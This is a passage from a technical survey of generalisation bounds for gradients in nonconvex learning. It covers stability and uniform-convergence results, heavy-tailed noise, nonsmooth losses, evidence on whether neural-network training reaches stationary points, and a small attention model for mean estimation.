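For the same number of steps, stability gives the smaller gap when T is below about p log n. At 10,000 steps, this requires more than about 720 parameters. But uniform convergence lets us keep training, whereas the stability total never falls below 0.19. With unlimited computation, stability gives the smaller total only above about 2,600 parameters, a threshold that grows like n^(2/3)/log n.

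A single pass over fresh samples always beats the stability bound. Uniform convergence can improve on the single pass, but only for small models or models whose gap bound does not depend on p. Stability would be the best tool for large models trained over many passes if β could be proved to stay small for them.

### Bounds that hold with high probability

Lei's theorem bounds an average over training sets. In 2024, Fan and Lei proved a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ over the training set and grows only logarithmically with 1/δ. Zhu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Stability and Sharper Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n^2)*, reduce its constants. If every per-sample gradient has norm at most G, the gap is at most

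2β + 4G(1 + e√(2 log(e/δ)))/√n + 38β ⌈log₂ n⌉ log(e/δ)

with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million samples and δ = 0.01, this is about 0.04G + 4,200β, whereas the average gap is at most G/√n + 4β, or 0.001G + 4β. The stability parameter therefore has to be of order 1/n or not much larger. With β = 1/n, the stability term is about 0.004.

A second theorem by Zhu and colleagues replaces G in the 1/√n term with the root-mean-square gradient norm on fresh samples at the trained θ. If that norm is 0.1 and G is 1, the term falls from 0.04 to about 0.0005. The improvement is largest when the model fits nearly every sample. If the population risk satisfies a strong growth condition, β is of order 1/n, and the algorithm reaches a training gradient of zero, then the population gradient is of order 1/n, up to logarithms.

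These theorems require the gradients to change by at most β for every outcome of the algorithm's random choices. The T/n argument for SGD does not guarantee this, because SGD draws the differing sample in some runs, and the gradients may then be 2G apart. Zhu and colleagues note that the known bounds for nonconvex SGD mean little once T exceeds n.

Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen fill part of this gap. They require stability only in mean square over the random choices, as Lei does. With high probability over the training set, they then bound the root-mean-square gap over those choices. They also improve the bound in two ways:

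- They remove the factor log n from the stability term, which Fan and Lei had asked about. For a million samples this factor is 14, or 20 in base 2.
- They replace the mean squared gradient in the sampling term with the variance, which is smaller by the squared norm of the population gradient.

Like Fan and Lei, they measure stability by the root mean square of the samples' influences instead of the largest influence. If 1% of the samples have ten times the influence of the others, using the root mean square makes the stability term about seven times smaller.

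For loss values and deterministic algorithms, the resulting bound is provably the best possible in the worst case, up to constants. Stronger guarantees for such algorithms therefore need either a smaller β or further assumptions about the problem.

### Fast rates without the number of parameters

Zhu and colleagues also use their gradient bound to control the excess risk. They assume that the loss is smooth with constant M and has bounded gradients, and that the population risk satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition with constant μ. If n is at least 16M² log(6/δ)/μ², the excess risk is at most of order

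‖∇R̂(A(S))‖² + R(θ₀)/n + 1/n² + β² log² n

for fixed M, μ, G and δ. With M = 1, μ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the required sample size is about 10,000 for any number of parameters. The sample size in the uniform argument of Xu and Zeevi grows in proportion to p.

The bound reaches order 1/n² up to logarithms only if the minimum risk R(θ₀) and β are both of order 1/n. Zhu and colleagues prove that β is of order 1/n for losses that are strongly convex on every sample, meaning that they curve upward at a rate of at least μ in every direction. Consider two runs whose training sets differ in one sample. Each gradient step shrinks the distance between them by a constant factor, and the differing sample adds at most 2G/(nM), so the distance never exceeds 2G/(nμ), regardless of the number of steps. Projected gradient descent takes on the order of log n steps, while SGD takes about n² steps, which is 1,000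 passes for 1,000 samples.

These conditions are hard to meet together. The loss of a linear predictor on one sample is flat in every direction perpendicular to that sample's features, so making it strongly convex requires a penalty such as μ‖θ‖²/2. The minimum risk then includes μ‖θ₀‖²/2 and can be at most 1/n only if ‖θ₀‖ is at most √(2/(μn)). For μ = 0.1 and 10,000 samples, the best parameter vector must have length below 0.045. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen assume the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition for the training loss instead of strong convexity. Their result covers every minimiser of a smooth training loss, even if the choice among minimisers is unstable, and again gives 1/n² when the minimum risk is low.

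### Gradients with infinite variance

If the per-sample gradient has infinite variance, Lei's term √(v/n) is infinite. *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* assumes only that, at every θ, the difference between a per-sample gradient and the population gradient has a q-th moment of at most σ^q, for some q between 1 and 2. The expected gap at the output is then at most

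4β + C σ n^(−(q−1)/q)

where C depends only on q and lies between 1 and 3. For q = 2 this is Lei's bound. With a million samples and σ = 1, the second term is 0.001 for q = 2, 0.024 for q = 1.5 and 0.3 for q = 1.2.

The proof follows Lei's until the step that needs the variance of ξᵢ. There it splits each deviation from the population gradient into a truncated part, shortened to length c if it is longer, and a remainder:

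- The truncated part has variance at most c^(2−q)σ^q, so its average over n samples has a typical length of about √(c^(2−q)σ^q/n). Truncation never moves two vectors further apart, so the stability argument still applies and adds 2β.
- The remainder has an expected length of at most σ^q/c^(q−1). The proof counts it twice, because it has to recentre the truncated part at zero.

A larger c increases the first error and reduces the second. The best c is of order σn^(1/q), or about 63,000 for q = 1.5 and a million samples. The truncation is used only in the proof, so the algorithm does not need to clip anything.

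This bound is possible because it concerns a single output. A union bound over a grid would need tails that fall much faster. But the paper also assumes that the loss is smooth with the same constant on every sample. Least squares meets this condition when the features are bounded, even if the errors in y have heavy tails. It does not when the features have power-law tails, because the curvature grows with the squared length of the feature vector.

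To bound β, the paper uses algorithms that limit the length of each step. Clipped SGD with threshold c and step size h moves at most ch per step, so two runs are at most 2chT apart after T steps. They differ with probability at most T/n, which gives β ≤ 2MchT√(T/n). Normalised SGD divides the average gradient of a small batch by its length, so every step has length h regardless of the noise. With a batch of B samples, this gives β ≤ 2MhT√(BT/n).

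Both bounds contain the total path length as an extra factor, because the paper does not assume bounded gradients at the output. Clipped SGD can therefore take only about n^(1/3) steps, and its population gradient norm is of order n^(−(q−1)/(3(3q−2))). For normalised SGD, the norm is of order n^(−(q−1)/(7q−6)), either with batches or with single samples and momentum. The table compares these rates for a million samples, with constants set to one. The last column shows the optimisation error of clipped SGD after one pass over fresh samples, which has no gap to add.

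| Finite moment q | Clipped SGD, stored data | Normalised SGD, stored data | Clipped SGD, fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.032 |
| 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.063 |
| 1.2 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.18 |

The first column is the training error of clipped SGD after only 100 steps. Even for q = 2, both methods on stored data have worse rates than Lei's rate of 0.1 for plain SGD under the stronger assumption about the gradients at the output.

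### Losses with kinks

For weakly convex losses, Lei compares the gradients of the two Moreau envelopes at the output. If the slope of each sample's loss is at most L and the weak convexity constant is κ, their expected difference is at most

4L/√n + √(32Lκd)

where d is the expected distance between the outputs on neighbouring training sets. For a fixed θ, d is zero and only the 4L/√n of Davis and Drusvyatskiy remains. The proof shows that a proximal step on the training loss preserves stability: it at most doubles the distance between two outputs and adds a term of order L/(κn). If the outputs of SGD stay within a bounded distance of the origin, d is of order T/n. The best number of steps is again of order n^(2/3), and the envelope gradient of the population risk is of order n^(−1/6).

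The October 2026 version of the heavy-tailed analysis drops weak convexity and bounds Goldstein stationarity instead. Each sample's loss can have its own maximum slope, and only the q-th moment of these slopes has to be finite. Because some samples may have arbitrarily steep losses, the paper measures stability on average over samples rather than for the worst one. It also compares the training loss and the population risk only after averaging both over a small ball, which removes the narrow bumps that invalidate a direct comparison.

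The algorithm, called online-to-nonconvex conversion, runs K phases of T steps. To reach Goldstein stationarity with radius a, it proceeds as follows:

1. Move θ by a displacement of length at most a/(2T), so that all points of a phase stay within a/2 of each other.
2. Pick a random point on the segment just travelled, shift it by a random vector of length at most a/2, and compute the gradient there on one random sample.
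3. Take a gradient step on the displacement itself, shorten it if it is too long, and use it for the next move.
4. At the end, return the average position of a randomly chosen phase.

The gradient is taken at a random point on the segment, so its expected inner product with the displacement equals the change in the smoothed loss along the segment, even across a kink. If a long run of moves fails to lower the loss, the gradients in a phase must nearly cancel, which is what Goldstein stationarity requires.

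For fixed a, the tolerance on the population risk is of order n^(−(q−1)/(3q−1)) and does not depend on p. For a million samples this is 0.063 if q = 2 and 0.14 if q = 1.5. But the constants are large. With q = 2, a = 0.1, and both L and the initial excess loss equal to one, the theorem gives a tolerance of at least 1.6 at this sample size, which is vacuous because an average of gradients has norm at most 1. Reducing the tolerance to 0.1 would take about 10¹² samples. With fresh samples, the algorithm's optimisation error alone bounds the tolerance. For q = 2 this bound falls like n^(−1/3), which is 0.01 for a million samples with constants set to one.

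## Large neural networks

Neural networks often have more parameters p than training samples n. Algorithmic stability bounds do not depend explicitly on p, but the known ones for nonconvex SGD become useless before the end of the first pass over the data. Uniform convergence of gradients extends to deep networks, but the known bounds need far more samples than parameters.

### Deep linear and sigmoid networks

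Zhou and Feng (2017), in *The Landscape of Deep Learning Algorithms*, extended the 2016 theorem to fully connected networks with l layers and squared loss. In their linear networks, each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix. Their sigmoid networks also apply the logistic function to every entry of the result. Mei and colleagues make assumptions about the gradient and the Hessian directly, while Zhou and Feng make them about the inputs and the weights:

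- Every weight matrix has a Frobenius norm of at most r.
- The inputs to a linear network have mean zero, bounded length and sub-Gaussian tails with scale τ.
- The inputs to a sigmoid network are independent normal variables with standard deviation τ.

Write d₀ for the number of inputs and w for the number of weights in the largest layer. For linear networks with τ ≤ 1 and r ≥ 1, the uniform gradient gap is, with high probability, at most a constant times

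τ √d₀ · r^(2l−1) · √(lw) · √(p log(nl)/n)

If all layers have the same size, lw equals p and the bound grows like p/√n, so n must grow like p² rather than p to keep the bound constant. For example, a network might have ten layers of 100 units each, 100 inputs equal to 1 or −1, and targets of length at most 10. With r = 1, a million samples and the constant set to one, the bound is about 4,000. This is larger than any possible gap, because per-sample gradients in this network have length at most about 630. Reducing the bound to 1 would take about 3 × 10¹³ samples.

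Larger weights make the bound much worse. With ten layers, raising r from 1 to 2 multiplies it by more than 500,000. The bound for sigmoid networks allows larger weights, because the logistic function has a slope of at most 1/4, so each layer can amplify a change in its input by at most r/4. The corresponding factor in the sigmoid bound is at most 1 for r ≤ 4, but about 262,000 for r = 8 and ten layers. This bound also grows at least as fast as p/√n. Zhou and Feng conclude that practitioners should keep weights small and avoid very wide layers, but this advice is based on an upper bound that may be far from the true gap.

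They also write that an approximate stationary point of the training loss is "thus close to the optima" of the population risk, which does not follow. If all the weights of a linear network with at least two layers are zero, every gradient is zero, but the network outputs zero for every input.

### Why isolated stationary points are rare

Zhou and Feng also show that if all Hessian eigenvalues of the population risk at a stationary point are at least ζ in absolute value, then for large enough n the training loss has a corresponding stationary point with the same index. Mei and colleagues needed the whole population risk to be strongly Morse. Zhou and Feng drop this requirement, but their result does not cover degenerate points, where some eigenvalue is zero. They acknowledge that deep linear networks have such points.

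Every stationary point of a linear network with three or more layers is degenerate, meaning that the Hessian there has a zero eigenvalue. Multiplying one weight matrix by a nonzero constant c and dividing the next by c leaves the network's output unchanged. Any stationary point with a nonzero weight therefore lies on a curve of stationary points, and the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue in the direction of that curve. If all the weights are zero, the whole Hessian is zero, because the loss depends on the weights only through products of at least three of them. The matching theorem for these networks is therefore correct, but there are no stationary points to which it applies.

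Sigmoid networks do not have this symmetry, and a small one can have isolated minima. Adding a hidden unit that the network does not need creates flat directions, because a unit with outgoing weights of zero can have any incoming weights without changing the network's output.

A network with more parameters than samples has no isolated minima that fit the data. Suppose the network has one output f and the loss is ½(f − y)². At a point where the network fits every sample exactly, the training Hessian is the average of ∇f∇fᵀ over the n samples, so it has at most n nonzero eigenvalues. With 100,000 parameters and 1,000 samples, at least 99,000 eigenvalues are zero.

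### When the model fits every sample

An exact fit also makes the gradient gap equal to the entire population gradient. As Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025) note in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, a nonnegative differentiable loss that averages zero over the training set has a zero gradient on every sample. Optimisation theory contributes nothing more, so any explanation of why the population gradient is small, if it is, must come entirely from the bound on the gap.

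In linear regression with more features than samples, a stationary point of the training loss may not be nearly stationary for the population risk. Suppose there are 10,000 independent standard normal features, 1,000 samples, and noiseless labels y = ⟨θ₀, x⟩ with ‖θ₀‖ = 1. With the loss ½(y − ⟨θ, x⟩)², the population gradient is θ − θ₀. Gradient descent from zero converges to the shortest θ that fits all the samples, which is the projection of θ₀ onto their span. The norm of the empirical gradient falls from about 3.3 to 0, but the norm of the population gradient falls only from 1 to about 0.95.

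Nonnegative M-smooth losses satisfy ‖∇R(θ)‖² ≤ 2M R(θ), so a model that does well on new data already has a small population gradient. With M = 1, a population risk of 0.005 implies a population gradient norm of at most 0.1. For a model that fits its data exactly, a gap bound is therefore useful only where it is easier to prove than a bound on the risk.

Not all large networks are in this situation. Sadrtdinov and colleagues note that many large foundation models cannot memorise their huge training sets, but a large pretrained model fine-tuned on a small data set can often memorise its data.

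### Uniform convergence of the loss can fail

A sharper uniform bound may not solve the problem. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) showed in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* that even the sharpest possible uniform bound on loss values can be useless. They first trained five-layer networks on MNIST. The test error fell like n^(−0.43), but two published bounds grew at least like n^0.68 because they depend on weight norms, which increased with n. With sixteen times as much data, the error fell by a factor of 3.3 and the bounds rose by a factor of at least 6.6.

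They then constructed a linear classifier for which no uniform bound works. Each input has a signal part 2yu, where y is the label, 1 or −1, and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The rest is normal noise, spread over many more features than there are samples, with a total variance of 32. Training consists of one gradient step per sample from zero, which adds yx to the weights. With 1,000 samples and a million noise features, the results are as follows:

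1. On a fresh sample, the signal contributes 4 to the score (the label times the output), and the noise contributes a random amount with standard deviation about 1. The classifier is wrong on about one sample in 25,000.
2. On a training sample, the classifier has also memorised the noise, which adds about 32. The score is about 36, so the training error is zero.
3. Take the training set S and reverse the sign of all its noise to obtain S′. The memorised noise now counts against the classifier, the scores are about −28, and it misclassifies every sample in S′.

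S′ is just as likely a training set as S, since the noise is symmetric. A uniform bound must hold for almost every data set and every classifier that training can produce from one of those data sets. Even if we exclude a quarter of all data sets, by probability, S and S′ both remain in at least half of the draws. The bound must then cover the classifier trained on S when it is evaluated on S′, where it misclassifies every point even though its population error is nearly 0. So the bound is close to 1, although the difference between training and population error is about 0.00004.

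Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units. It learned to separate two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions, using 4,000 to 65,000 samples. The test error fell like 1/√n. But when they moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all of them.

### Replies and the case of gradients

Nagarajan and Kolter state two limits of their result. It applies to bounds on the absolute difference between training and population error, so a one-sided bound could avoid it, though they know of no easy way to prove one. It also does not rule out uniform convergence for networks trained with explicit regularisation such as weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step.

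Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, reply that uniform convergence can still be one step of a proof. They replace the trained classifier with a surrogate that fits the training data less closely but belongs to a class with a small uniform bound, then bound the difference in risk between the two. In the linear example, removing the memorised noise from the weights leaves a classifier that has very few parameters and makes no errors. On fresh data, it differs from the original about once in 25,000 samples. Nagarajan and Kolter had considered this surrogate and objected that a bound for it does not fully explain why the original classifier works. A full explanation also needs the comparison on fresh data, which depends on knowing how the noise is distributed.

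Their theorem concerns loss values and does not carry over directly to gradients. In the linear example, the gradient of the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−score)), is −yx on a sample with a large negative score. At the classifier trained on S, the gradient norm is almost zero on S, about 0.002 on the population, and 6/√n, or 0.19, on S′. A uniform bound that covers S′ therefore has to be about a hundred times larger than the true gap between the training and population gradients, but it still shrinks like 1/√n. The gap is below 0.3 for every weight vector because the noise vectors of different samples are almost perpendicular, so their average is short.

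The 2018 bound of Foster and colleagues is far too large here because it grows with the length of the weight vector. That length is 6√n, so the main term of the bound is 192 at every sample size.

Even the correct gradient bound gives little information about the risk. The logistic loss is convex, so the excess risk is at most the gradient norm times the distance to the best weights. With a gradient bound of 6/√n and a distance of order 6√n, this product is about 36 for every n, while the loss at zero weights is only 0.69. The failure for loss values therefore also occurs in the step from gradients to risk.

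The ReLU experiment measured classification errors, which do not determine the gradient gap. On the misclassified points, the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output is at least half its maximum, so the empirical gradient over those points can be small only if the output's gradients with respect to the weights are small or cancel. For general ReLU losses, the lower bound of Foster and colleagues already shows that the gradient gap can depend on p.

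### Does training reach stationary points?

A bound on the gap between the training and population gradients is most useful when the training gradient is small. In *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) trained the image classifier ResNet-101 on ImageNet with the standard schedule, which cuts the step size tenfold every 30 epochs. The training loss levelled off within each stage, but the norm of the full training gradient stayed roughly constant.

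They tested three explanations. With constant step sizes, smaller steps led to larger gradients, and extending one run from 90 to 300 epochs did not reduce the gradient norm. Kinks in the loss are not the cause either, since the same happened with Transformer-XL, a language model they describe as differentiable. Third, noise could inflate the measured norm. The estimate did fall from 2.68 with 640 images to 0.70 with the largest batches, but it levelled off there.

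These estimates fit the formula ‖∇R̂‖² + v/B for a batch of B images, with a per-sample variance v of about 4,300, so they also indicate the size of the sampling error. For ImageNet's 1.28 million images, the gap between the training and population gradients at a point chosen independently of the data would be about 0.06, less than a tenth of the training gradient's norm. The gap at the trained point may be larger, but the training gradient alone is too large to allow a small bound on the population gradient.

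Zhang and colleagues suggest that the weights keep oscillating. In their two-parameter example, 100 sin θ₁ sin θ₂, gradient descent converges for step sizes below 0.02. With a step size of 0.04, it ends up cycling among a few points, where the average loss is constant but the gradient is not zero. For networks, they prove that the average change in the training loss per step tends to zero, which does not require the gradient to vanish.

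Later measurements show that the outcome depends on the task. Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024), in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, measured image classifiers and language models trained with SGD with momentum and with AdamW (Adam with weight decay). Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, trained a language model with 120 million parameters on 200 billion tokens (word fragments). *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* (2026) covers small fully connected networks.

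| Measurements by | Model and data | Gradient norm during training |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | ResNet-101, ImageNet | roughly constant |
| Zhang and colleagues | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | falls to zero |
| Tran and colleagues | ResNet-18, ImageNet | rises |
| Tran and colleagues | GPT-2, a large text corpus | hardly falls |
| Tran and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, and BERT, web text | falls with a good optimiser |
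| Defazio | Language model, web text | more than doubles near the end |
| *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics* | Small smooth networks | falls steadily in the first layer |

The pattern depends partly on whether a model can fit every sample. Sadrtdinov and colleagues tested this by training convolutional networks with 8 or 64 channels on CIFAR-10. At small step sizes, the larger network converged to a minimum, while the smaller one settled at a nonzero loss that depended on the step size. So networks that fit all their data do reach stationary points, but the training gradient is zero there, so the gap between the training and population gradients is the whole population gradient.

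Defazio's result has a separate cause. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which make the output independent of the length of the preceding weights. Gradient steps then lengthen the weights, because the gradient is perpendicular to them, and weight decay shortens them again. When the two effects balance, SGD with step size h and weight decay λ satisfies

‖gradient‖/‖weights‖ = √(2λ/h)

For λ = 0.0001, this ratio is 0.045 at h = 0.1 and 0.45 at h = 0.001, so lowering the step size during training increases the gradient norm. In practice, when h falls quickly, the ratio rises more slowly than the formula predicts. Defazio reduces the weight decay in proportion to the step size, which largely removes the increase and also lowers the loss. He measured gradients on batches of training data, where noise dominates the norm, so the norm of the full gradient may not have doubled.

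Normalisation also makes the gradient norm an ambiguous target. Multiplying the weights before a normalisation layer by ten leaves every prediction unchanged, but it divides both the gradient for those weights and the gap between their training and population gradients by ten.

### Measuring gradients on held-out data

The most direct test would compare the gradient on the training set with the gradient on held-out data. Lei and Tang did this for a small classifier, but comparisons for large networks seem to be rare. Noise inflates the norm of a single held-out gradient, as in the ImageNet estimates. The inner product of gradients computed on two independent held-out batches at the same θ avoids this problem. Its expected value is exactly ‖∇R(θ)‖² because the noise in the two batches is independent.

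When a language model reads each text only once, every new batch is held-out data until the optimiser uses it, so two halves of a batch are enough to estimate the squared norm of the population gradient. The usual training logs do not include this estimate. *OPEN-1B* (2026), on the training of a billion-parameter language model, reports the norm of the batch gradient, which had a median of 0.128 over about 81,000 steps, excluding the first 1,300. If the batches are new text, the square of this norm overestimates the squared norm of the population gradient on average, by an amount that the logs do not report separately.

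### Stationarity as a target

Gruntkowska, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Broximal Alignment for Global Non-Convex Optimization*, argue that stationarity is the wrong goal even where training achieves it. They note that stationary points can be saddles or plateaus, and cite Defazio's result as evidence that gradient norms may not track progress in practice. They propose an idealised algorithm that repeatedly moves to the lowest point within a fixed distance t. It reaches a global minimum in finitely many steps if these moves never overshoot a particular minimiser and every worse local minimum has another point at least as low within distance t. The function |x| + 10 sin x, which has infinitely many local minima, meets these conditions for t = 2π.

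The objection is correct for general nonconvex losses. Gradient domination resolves it for the classifier and robust regression, but nobody has proved that the population risk of large networks satisfies this condition. The alternative algorithm requires a global search within a ball at each step. Gruntkowska and colleagues acknowledge that this search can be as hard as the original problem, and they present the algorithm as a theoretical tool. Applied to the training loss, it would find a training minimum, but conclusions about new data would still require a bound on the difference between training and population loss.

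*On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* studies ordinary training without assuming that it ends at a fixed point. It extends algorithmic stability to the long-run behaviour of weights that keep oscillating.

### A small attention model

For models with few parameters, comparing training on a sample with training on the population still gives strong results. In *Adaptive Mean Estimation by In-Context Learning*, Eppert, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) apply this comparison to a simplified transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The model receives n numbers drawn from either a normal or a uniform distribution, and has to estimate the centre without information about which distribution it is. For normal data, the best estimate is the average. For uniform data, the midpoint between the smallest and largest numbers is much better, with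 a mean squared error of 0.00026 compared with 0.0067 for the average when n = 150 and the variance is 1.

The model's attention heads compute a weighted average of the numbers x₁, …, xₙ, with weights proportional to exp(λxᵢ). For λ = 0 this is the ordinary average, and for very large positive or negative λ it approaches the largest or smallest number. Averaging the results for λ and −λ gives an estimator that ranges from the ordinary average to the midpoint between the smallest and largest numbers. The model has two such estimators, each with its own λ. A gate uses other attention heads to infer the type of distribution and choose between the two estimators.

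Eppert and colleagues study a setting where each training sample is a whole task, consisting of n numbers and their true centre. They prove that gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) on the training loss learns a nearly optimal procedure for estimating the centre if the number of tasks is at least of order n^(1+a), up to logarithms, for any small a > 0. The error on new tasks is then (1 + o(1))/n for normal data, where o(1) tends to zero as n grows, and of order n^(−2+a) for uniform data.

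A fixed tolerance on the gradient gap would not be enough for this, because the gradient that drives the second estimator's λ keeps shrinking. This λ has to grow to about n^(1−a), and its speed is of order 1/(nλ²). Sampling error has to stay small relative to the gradient throughout training, much as the localised bound of Xu and Zeevi compares the gap with the distance to the optimum.

The proof assumes that training first adjusts the gate and then the two values of λ, that the heads that identify the distribution stay fixed, and that the spread of the true centres is small. In experiments, Eppert and colleagues trained the gate and the values of λ together on 8,000 tasks of 150 numbers each. Over ten runs, the median error for normal data stayed near the error of the average, while the median error for uniform data fell below the error of the average, towards that of the midpoint. The model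 had only 22 trainable parameters, so there were more than 360 tasks per parameter.
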